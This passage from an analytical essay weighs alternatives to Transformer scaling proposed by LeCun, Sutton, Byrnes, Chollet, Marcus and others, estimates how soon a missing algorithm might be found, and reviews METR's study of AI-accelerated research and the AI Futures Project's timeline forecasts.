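The planning was less independent than the success rates suggest. The researchers divided each pick-and-place task into steps by supplying pictures of two intermediate stages, with the object in the gripper and then near its destination. They also had to try several camera positions by hand. Prediction errors build up over longer sequences, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes the results of JEPA planning as "promising yet still limited".

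V-JEPA 2 changes what a network predicts much more than what it's made of. The encoder, with up to a billion parameters, and the 300-million-parameter predictor are both Transformers. The method also benefits from scaling. More videos, a larger encoder, longer training and higher resolution together raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 4 points. This puts LeCun's proposal at position 4 on Byrnes's list, near the border with position 3.

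LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it "starts with fundamental research", according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, citing TechCrunch, reports that in September 2026 co-founder Michael Rabbat, who also worked on V-JEPA 2, said the company was still researching and building, and gave no product plans or timetable.

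Some competing world models do generate images. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a Transformer that generates images, video and 3D scenes, and the company claims that the model keeps improving with more training computation. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) reports that PAN 2, from a university in Abu Dhabi, predicts an internal representation and then reconstructs the video, which lets people check its predictions against what really happens.

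Supporters of scaling can reply that language models already learn world models as a by-product of predicting text. The models' results on ARC-AGI-3, where they work out the rules of unfamiliar games, support this. But those games use small grids and a handful of actions, so the results are weak evidence that the models can handle real objects.

### Sutton and Silver: learn from experience

Richard Sutton, who wrote the Bitter Lesson, is also a critic of language models. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, argue that imitating human data cannot take AI far beyond human knowledge. They want agents to learn over long periods from the consequences of their own actions. The rewards would come from the world, such as a measured heart rate or exam result, instead of from a person's opinion of an answer. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton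 and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that "all learning is continual," and he doesn't regard learning during use as an extra feature.

The basic mechanism is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s. The agent estimates the value V of each situation, meaning the reward it expects from then on. After each action it compares the old estimate with a better-informed one:

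error = r + γV(next) − V(current)

Here r is the reward just received, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the current situation has an estimated value of 5, the action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a situation worth 6, and γ is 0.9. The error is 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 1.4. If the agent adds a tenth of this error to its estimate, the estimate rises to 5.14. This lets the agent learn from every step without waiting for the final outcome. Transformer notes that the brain's dopamine system appears to use the same algorithm.

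When there are too many situations to list, a neural network estimates the values, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to reduce the error. The arithmetic is still mostly matrix multiplication.

Games provide the clearest evidence that learning without human data can work better. AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely from self-play and won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That version had started by imitating human games. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh, Silver and colleagues went further by having a program discover the learning rule itself. Their rule outperformed the best hand-designed rules on a standard set of 57 Atari games. The rule was a neural network built around an LSTM.

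Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games. Most work offers none of these. The scaling camp also has a strong argument for starting with human text. Suppose a task requires 20 correct decisions in a row, each with ten options. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so it will almost certainly never receive a reward. If pretraining gives it a 50% chance of making each decision correctly, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, which is enough for trial and error to begin. Reasoning models combine pretraining with trial and error in this way, although their developers normally freeze the weights before release.

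Some people at Anthropic expect continual learning to require less radical change than Sutton expects. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning may be "not as difficult as it seems", and the researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would arrive in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue learning from experience. The proposal belongs at position 4 if dropping human data and letting the weights keep changing count as substantive changes. It doesn't change the basic operation or require a particular architecture.

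### Byrnes: find the learning algorithm of the cortex

By 2025 Byrnes had become much more confident that language models would not reach AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that people are working around the gap with huge amounts of computation and engineering. Byrnes does not expect more kinds of data, reinforcement learning or surrounding software to close that gap. Byrnes's test for AGI is whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help.

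Byrnes's existence proof is the human cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes believes that the cortex starts out more or less random and uses a single learning algorithm throughout. People with the same brain design learned to farm, do science and build rockets, although evolution could not have prepared them specifically for any of these. A person can also learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without anyone redesigning their brain.

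Byrnes guesses that a human-level system of this kind could train from scratch on something like one gaming GPU, with a thousandth of the computation that developers used to train language models in 2022. A thousandth of the computation used to train Chinchilla, a model from that year, is about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, which would take roughly ten weeks on a chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second.

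Nobody has built such a system. Byrnes acknowledges that dozens of theories about the cortical layers contradict one another, and that the simulations based on them are "unimpressive toy models". Byrnes also believes that language models won't scale to superintelligence, but doesn't argue for this in the post. The best evidence is therefore the brain, which proves that some algorithm can produce human-level general intelligence but not that Transformers can't.

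Byrnes also argues that the algorithm must be fairly simple because it has to fit in the genome. This is a loose limit, because the genome has room for something far more complicated than the few pages of code needed to define and train a Transformer. One critic, commenting on *Foom & Doom 1*, calls the brain "way more complex than LLMs". Another reader, commenting on a different copy of the post, quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex".

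In 2026, Byrnes argued more specifically in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that a model cannot acquire a person's ability to keep learning just by imitating what people write. To imitate someone through a year of studying physics, a model with frozen weights would need activations that reproduce the effects of a year of changes in that person's brain. Byrnes thinks such a network cannot come close to representing the right way to continue, however long its context.

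Byrnes says that if developers instead collected new data and ran gradient descent in a loop, the lasting learning would come from the training code rather than from imitation. Byrnes leaves open whether such a system could work, which is a large concession in the dispute about architecture because that code could train a Transformer.

According to a summary of *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, the revised edition of Byrnes's series on brain-like AGI emphasizes continual learning and model-based reinforcement learning, which uses a learned world model to choose actions. Byrnes's proposal therefore overlaps with LeCun's and Sutton's. Byrnes accepts that the new approach would be a kind of machine learning, and objects only to calling it "just" another kind. The approach might use only familiar arithmetic, so position 4 fits best, though position 5 is still possible.

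### Chollet: search for programs

François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, thinks deep learning handles only one of two kinds of abstraction. Networks are good at judging by similarity, as in recognising a face, but Chollet thinks exact, step-by-step rules need discrete programs. In 2025 Chollet and Mike Knoop founded Ndea, a company that aims to use networks to guide a search for programs.

The search needs this guidance because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. With 100 basic operations, such as "rotate the grid" or "recolour the largest shape", there are 10 billion sequences of five. If a network can narrow each step to the five most promising operations, only 3,125 sequences remain. The search runs each one on the examples and keeps those that give the right output. A program that works on all the examples may also be simple enough to work on new cases,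 so a few examples can be enough.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is an example of this kind of search. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for the schoolbook method and 49 for Volker Strassen's 1969 method applied twice. Google also reported that AlphaEvolve made a matrix-multiplication routine used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

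A system like this only partly uses matrix multiplication. The network that proposes programs uses it, but the programs can contain other kinds of steps, which a conventional processor may carry out. If those steps are essential to AGI, as Chollet's view implies, position 5 is correct.

The scaling camp can reply that a language model can do the search itself, in its chain of thought. When OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI in 2024, Chollet suggested that it was searching through programs written in natural language. If so, the result supports his view that earlier models lacked search, but it weakens the case for position 5, because the network searched using its ordinary operations.

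### Marcus: add symbols and rules

Gary Marcus's objection dates from the 1990s and concerns rules that apply to any value of a variable. Suppose a simple network learns to copy four-digit binary numbers but is trained only on even ones. Their last digit is always 0, so the network learns to output 0 there whatever the input. Given 1111, it answers 1110. A program with the rule "output = input" would copy every number correctly. Marcus proposes neurosymbolic hybrids as a remedy.

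AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, is one of the best examples. Suppose it has to prove that a triangle with two equal sides, AB and AC, also has equal angles at B and C. A symbolic program applies rules of geometry to derive everything it can from the known facts. If that doesn't complete the proof, a language model proposes a new point, such as the midpoint D of the third side. The symbolic program can then show that the three sides of triangle ABD equal the corresponding sides of triangle ACD, so the angles at B and C are equal.

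AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier method. Its symbolic program alone solved 14. Adding the network raised the total to 25, but the network could not have checked the proofs by itself. The symbolic program matches facts to rules, which is not matrix multiplication, so the design fits position 5. However, the program also uses some matrix arithmetic, because part of it solves systems of linear equations.

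A year later, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in ordinary prose, without a symbolic program. This result is the strongest reply to Marcus because it shows that a network can learn such reasoning well enough without built-in rules. Marcus argued in the same year that language models' use of code interpreters had vindicated the hybrid approach. This fairly describes many products, but it supports a weaker claim than position 5, because a tool can make a system cheaper and more reliable without being necessary for general intelligence.

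### New architecture companies

In 2025, the start-up Pathway introduced Dragon Hatchling, a language model architecture that it describes as a large network of neurons that interact locally. While the model reads, the connection between two neurons grows stronger when one becomes active after the other, so the connections hold the model's working memory. Only a small fraction of the neurons are active at a time.

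Pathway reports that Dragon Hatchling matches a GPT-2-style Transformer at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using the same training data. To run it efficiently on GPUs, the company rewrote the model's local interactions as matrix multiplications, ReLUs and a form of linear attention. Developers still train its lasting weights by backpropagation. The new architecture therefore still relies on matrix multiplication, and matching an outdated design at small sizes doesn't show that it can do anything Transformers can't. Position 4 fits Pathway's ambitions, but its results so far seem closer to position 3.

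Jerry Tworek, who helped lead development of OpenAI's reasoning models, left in January 2026 and founded Core Automation. According to press reports, the company aims to build models that keep learning during use, need far less data and might not use the Transformer. These aims were presented to investors, so they show where an experienced insider sees a weakness, but not whether his remedy works.

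| Proposal | What is missing | Mechanism | Best result | What changes | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA (LeCun) | World model | Predict embeddings and plan with them | 80% (cup) and 65% (box) in pick-and-place | Mainly the training objective | 4, near 3 |
| Experience (Sutton, Silver) | Learning from one's own actions | Trial and error with lasting updates | 100–0 against a Go program that began with human games | Training | 4 |
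| Brain-like algorithm (Byrnes) | The cortex's way of learning | Unknown | Only the brain itself | Architecture and training | 4, perhaps 5 |
| Program search (Chollet) | Discrete programs | A network guides the search | 4×4 matrix product in 48 multiplications | Adds other operations | 5 |
| Neurosymbolic AI (Marcus) | Rules over variables | A network works with a symbolic program | 25 of 30 geometry problems | Adds other operations | 5 |
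| Dragon Hatchling (Pathway) | Brain-like local memory | Connections strengthen during reading | Level with GPT-2-style models up to 1 billion parameters | Architecture | 4 in ambition |
| Core Automation (Tworek) | Lasting learning from little data | Undisclosed | Aims only | Probably architecture and training | Probably 4 |

Most of these proposals change the objective, the learning procedure or the architecture. Chollet and Marcus want other operations as well, but both would keep neural networks for part of the work. Nobody in the table holds position 6.

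### What a different operation would look like

In 2020, Byrnes gave probabilistic programming as an example. The programmer writes a program that makes random choices to produce data, and the computer works backwards to find the choices that best explain an observation. One common method starts with a guess, changes part of it and compares how well the two versions explain the data. It always accepts a better version, and it sometimes accepts a worse one so that it doesn't get stuck. For instance, if the new version is half as probable, it accepts it half the time. Different guesses can take different branches of the program, so they are hard to process together as one large matrix.

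Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum used this approach in 2015 to recognise handwritten characters after seeing one example of each. Their program represented each character as a sequence of pen strokes. Its error rate was 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people and 8% for a deep network. Two years later, a network that compared images through a series of glimpses had an error rate of 1.5%, though it learned from more background examples. The approach had helped with data efficiency, but it wasn't essential to the task.

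In the comments on *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, Byrnes conceded that at least one algorithm for probabilistic programs is built partly from ordinary deep-learning tools.

Symbolic search is a clearer departure from matrix multiplication. Suppose a solver must make three statements true: "A or B", "not A or C" and "not B or C". It first sets C to false. The second statement then requires A to be false and the third requires B to be false, but that makes the first statement false. The solver goes back and sets C to true. At each step, it looks up a statement, follows a consequence or undoes a choice, and the next step depends on the result. The solver computes no weighted sums, and GPUs are poorly suited to so much branching.

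Spiking hardware still computes weighted sums, as matrix multiplication does. A chip such as Intel's Loihi 2 does work mainly when an artificial neuron sends a spike. In the simplest case, a spike counts as 1 and silence as 0, so the receiving neuron adds the weights of the inputs that fired. If 5% of the inputs fire, the chip can skip 95% of the additions, which can save a great deal of energy.

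### Language models without matrix multiplication

In 2024 Rui-Jie Zhu, Jason Eshraghian and colleagues built language models that don't use matrix multiplication when they run. They restricted the weights in the dense layers to −1, 0 and 1. A row of weights (1, 0, −1) applied to the inputs (2, 3, 5) gives 2 − 5 = −3, which takes one subtraction and no multiplications.

Attention was harder to replace because it multiplies activations by other activations, and these can't all be limited to −1, 0 or 1 without losing too much information. The team instead used a gated recurrent memory, which multiplies lists of numbers entry by entry, as an LSTM's gates do. Their model, with 2.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, averaged 49.9% on six language benchmarks, compared with 50.7% for a comparable Transformer.

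Microsoft tested the same three possible weights on much more data. Its 2025 BitNet model has about 2 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Microsoft reports an average score of 54.2 across a range of benchmarks, compared with 55.2 for Qwen2.5, an ordinary model of similar size from Alibaba. BitNet's weights take up 0.4 gigabytes, compared with 2.6 for Qwen's. But BitNet keeps standard attention, so it only partly avoids multiplication.

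A competent language model can therefore do without matrix multiplication as chip designers use the term. Mathematically, each plain layer still multiplies its input by a matrix, but that matrix contains only three different numbers. Training still relies on full multiplication because gradient descent needs to make small changes to the weights. The developers keep a precise copy of each weight, adjust it as usual and round it whenever the model makes a prediction. These models are also small, so they don't show that the method would work at the scale of the best systems.

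Logic-gate networks depart further, because they replace the weighted sum. Each unit takes two inputs, a and b, and applies a logic gate such as AND, OR or XOR. Felix Petersen and colleagues found a way to train these networks by gradient descent. During training, inputs can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so AND becomes a × b and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. Each unit computes a mixture of all 16 possible gates, and training adjusts the proportions. After training, each unit keeps only the gate with the largest proportion.

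In 2024 a network of 61 million such gates correctly classified 86.3% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten kinds of object. Results on language have been much weaker. A recurrent version from 2025 scored between 4 and 5 BLEU on English-to-German translation, close to the score of a small conventional recurrent network in the same experiment but far below the 28.4 that the big Transformer reached in 2017. The experiment was tiny by comparison and ran on hardware designed for matrices, so it can't show how good such networks might become with the years of tuning that Transformers have had.

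## How soon a missing algorithm could be found

None of the proposed alternatives has yet matched the leading language models across the range of work that AGI would have to cover. Even if language models aren't enough, AGI may not be a long way off, because the timing also depends on how long researchers take to find whatever is missing.

### The age of the last advance

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander assumes for the sake of argument that language models can't become AGI, and estimates how long the missing breakthrough would take to find. Sceptics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say that AI took its wrong turn with the Transformer and the language models that followed, so Alexander assumes the breakthrough would be about as large as the Transformer. The last advance of that size came nine years ago. He applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has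 lasted for some time will probably last about as long again, and gets a median wait of nine more years and a 25% chance of a breakthrough within three.

Both numbers follow from the assumption that today is a random point in the gap between the last advance and the next. Let T be the number of years since the last advance, and f the share of the gap that has already passed. On this assumption, f is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The whole gap lasts T/f years, so the remaining wait is longer than t years whenever f is below T/(T + t). Therefore

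P(wait > t) = T / (T + t)

With T = 9, this probability is 1/2 at t = 9 and 3/4 at t = 3, which gives Alexander's two figures. The formula also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years and a 10% chance of waiting more than 81.

The result depends heavily on which advance starts the clock. The table applies the formula to the later entries in Alexander's list of landmarks:

| Last advance that counts | Years since, in 2026 | 25% chance within | Median wait | Chance within 5 years |
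|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 8% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 24% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 56% |
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |

The count could reasonably start in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability, and identified reasoning models as the cause. But those models are still Transformers, so 2024 should count only if the fault lies in how models are trained rather than in their architecture.

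The formula also leaves out every gap before the current one, including the 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning. We could instead assume that advances at least as large as the Transformer arrive at random but at a constant average rate. The list has two in the 59 years since 1967, or about one every 30 years, which gives a 25% chance of another within about 8 years and a median wait of about 20 years. A constant rate is probably too pessimistic, because far more people work on AI now than in the 1970s.

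Alexander uses this growth to answer the objection that researchers have already made the easy discoveries. He argues that fields usually gain researchers as discoveries get harder, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. Because AI has gained researchers unusually fast, he treats Lindy's Law as an upper bound on the wait.

A more serious weakness is that the estimate concerns the next large advance, which may not be the one AGI needs. Reasoning models were a large advance, but they did not give models a way to store new concepts in their weights. If the next large advance had an even chance of supplying the missing algorithm, a 25% chance of such an advance within three years would mean about a 13% chance of finding the algorithm in that time.

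Researchers would also need time to turn a discovery into a working system. Five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander says companies spent most of that time building up to the necessary scale, which they have now reached. This argument is plausible for a design that trains on text, but less convincing for a method that learns from its own experience in the world, because extra chips don't speed up a robot's physical interactions.

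Alexander also expects companies to avoid risky new approaches while language models keep improving with scale. If progress stopped, he thinks they would spend a few months trying existing proposals until one worked. This assumes that a workable proposal already exists. If companies do avoid new approaches until then, that also weakens his estimate, because discoveries should come more slowly while companies have little reason to look for them.

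Some companies are looking for a missing algorithm anyway. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, left Google in June 2026 to lead architecture research at OpenAI, according to Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026). The article also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that after five years of scaling the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

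### Altman's next architecture

In March 2026 Marcus drew attention to a talk in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, bet that "there is another new architecture to find" that would improve on Transformers as much as they had improved on LSTMs. *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* contrasts this with Altman's claim 14 months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and lists other technology leaders who Marcus thinks have lost faith in pure scaling.

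The talk appears to be one that Altman gave to student programmers at Stanford on 14 February. According to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026), he told second-year students that they would graduate into a world with AGI, which implies a date of about 2028. A commenter on Marcus's newsletter who had watched the whole talk objected that Altman never said AGI needed a new architecture, and that he instead expected AGI to come first and then help people find one. In June Altman called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*.

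Altman's bet was therefore compatible with Marcus's view, but it wasn't the concession Marcus took it for. A new architecture that saved as much computation over Transformers as Transformers did over LSTMs would make AGI cheaper if Transformers could reach it anyway, and would make it achievable if Transformers could reach it only at a cost nobody can pay. An optimist and a sceptic can both expect such an architecture. They disagree about whether AGI could be reached without it, which Altman's bet doesn't address.

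### Research at twice the old pace

The next gap could be shorter than earlier ones if researchers search with AI's help, as Altman advises. The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, which published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff.

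METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, METR says it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's capability index, the pace had risen by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though training compute still contributed to progress.

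Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI in research. Most of this came from AI assisting human researchers rather than working independently. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

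Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, so it had a commercial interest in appearing to progress quickly.

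METR acknowledged that its figure could be too high for two reasons. The index uses tasks with answers that are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is a return to normal.

If the search for new algorithms had also doubled in pace, Alexander's three years would shrink to 1.5 and his nine years to 4.5. With METR's lower figure of 1.3, they would shrink to about 2.3 and 6.9 years. But METR measured how fast models improve, which can speed up without researchers making fundamental discoveries more often.

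### Pachocki's warning about 2027

OpenAI's Pachocki expects fundamental discoveries to speed up. In the post that published OpenAI's perplexity figures, he warned that many fundamental advances in pretraining could come in quick succession "as soon as 2027", Free Press Journal reports. He argued that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, so an AI system that is good at research might find many of them quickly. He compared this to mathematics, where a single model upgrade was enough for AI to start answering long-standing questions one after another. He also disclosed that AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models.

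The comparison with mathematics is only partly convincing. A model can check a proof quickly with a program such as Lean, but it can test an idea about pretraining only by training networks. If the missing algorithm helps mainly at large scale, an automated researcher would need a lot of computation to recognise it. An algorithm that already helps small networks would be much easier to find.

OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards building, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning, according to The Indian Express. An avalanche in 2027 would therefore have to begin with less capable systems, unless OpenAI finishes early.

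### New algorithms or faster old ones

The best-documented achievements of automated AI research are improvements to existing methods. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code*. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports that AlphaEvolve, the Google program that sped up matrix multiplication, also recovered 0.7% of Google's total computing resources. These gains save money and allow more experiments, but they don't change the learning algorithm.

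Anthropic's engineers also merge about eight times as much code as they used to, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Some evidence suggests that automated search can go further. The program that Oh, Silver and colleagues built discovered a learning rule that beat the best human designs on Atari games, and OpenAI's model devised a new method to prove the local smoothing conjecture. Language models can also write any program, so they can try tree searches, symbolic rules and other designs outside the usual neural-network methods. In 2020 Byrnes doubted that an automated search could cover such a large space of designs. That doubt is weaker now that language models can read the research literature and choose which ideas to test.

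How people score an automated searcher's work will affect what it finds. Developers can measure training speed and prediction error within hours or days, but the benefits of an algorithm for lasting learning might appear only after a model had studied many subjects in turn. An early version would probably predict text less well than a Transformer that thousands of people have spent years refining, so a system that keeps only immediate improvements would discard it. Automation could therefore double the pace of refinement while doing much less to shorten the search for a new kind of learning. Developers could reduce this problem by rewarding lasting learning directly, which they can do without knowing what algorithm would produce it.

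### What surveys say about scaling

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. AAAI surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a panel report it published in March 2025.

This is good evidence that most respondents doubted the strong scaling hypothesis, but much weaker evidence of how far away they thought AGI was. Someone who agreed with gwern that AGI needs a few more tweaks, and expected people to find them within five years, could also have answered "unlikely". It is also unclear from the phrase "current AI approaches" whether the respondents blamed the architecture, the training or the basic operation. And they answered before most of the progress from reasoning models.

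Larger surveys have asked about dates instead. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers, the most recent large survey as of early 2026 according to a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*). The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116.

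A gap of 69 years between two such similar milestones suggests that respondents did not have settled views about either. Sarma and colleagues report that different wording can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. They also find that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models of computing growth have all moved earlier, which makes the direction of change more credible than any particular date. But hardly any of the field's forecasts have come due, so nobody can check which method works best.

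### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The prominent forecasts with the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027". Its milestones concern AI research. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly one good enough that a company would prefer an all-AI research staff to the world's best human researchers working without AI.

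In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the AI Futures Project, moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The group had been forecasting this milestone from the length of the programming tasks that models can complete. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what task length would be enough to reach it. They now preferred to forecast from a measure of how much AI speeds up engineers, but their dates barely changed.

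METR's study then changed the forecasts sharply. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, and this is a much higher bar than matching the median adult. In both forecasts, they assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

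The group estimated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about what one gets by attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). It then used several methods to forecast the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of its full model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extend the recent growth in research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
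| Extend the growth in how much each point on the capability index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Several of the methods depend on data from Anthropic, so the agreement among these dates is less impressive than it looks. The February figure also depends on an estimate that surprised the group, because even the most aggressive version of its model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. At the low end of METR's range, the same calculation would give an AI-driven speed-up of only about 1.2, which is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

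The methods all extrapolate the pace of research as a whole, without separately estimating when a missing algorithm would be found. They therefore assume either that nothing essential is missing or that the same trend will supply it. This is reasonable if today's kind of model can become a superhuman researcher, which could then look for whatever AGI still lacks, but it fails if research itself needs the missing ingredient. A scientist who spends years on a problem, for example, gradually learns which approaches are worth trying. If a model can't get that kind of judgment from notes and long contexts, automated research might stall before it finds the algorithm that would provide it.

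### The case for a longer wait

That dependence is the best reason to expect AGI later than these forecasts suggest. According to METR, AI in October 2026 was still mainly an assistant and could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR saw signs that AI's independent work would soon matter more, and it saw no serious obstacle to this within the next 12 months. But METR said it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

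AGI may also need several discoveries, and nobody knows how many. In August 2025 Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* suggested that memory, continuous learning, judgment and insight might be missing, but said the real gap was unclear. It compared AI to computer graphics in the 1980s and 1990s, when each year's films looked astonishingly real until the next year's added something, such as convincing hair, that made the earlier ones look like cartoons. If AGI needs three advances the size of the Transformer, one after another, and each takes eight years, the last will arrive around 2050.

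The growth in computation can't continue at its recent rate for long either, because another five years of it would multiply spending on AI hardware almost a hundredfold. The length of the tasks that models can complete, one measure of progress, has been growing about tenfold a year, but *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's study found no sign of a slowdown at Anthropic by October 2026, and the post still gives a median of three years to AGI. But if AGI has not arrived by the time spending levels off, researchers will have to find the missing algorithm without the rapid growth in experiments they have relied on so far.
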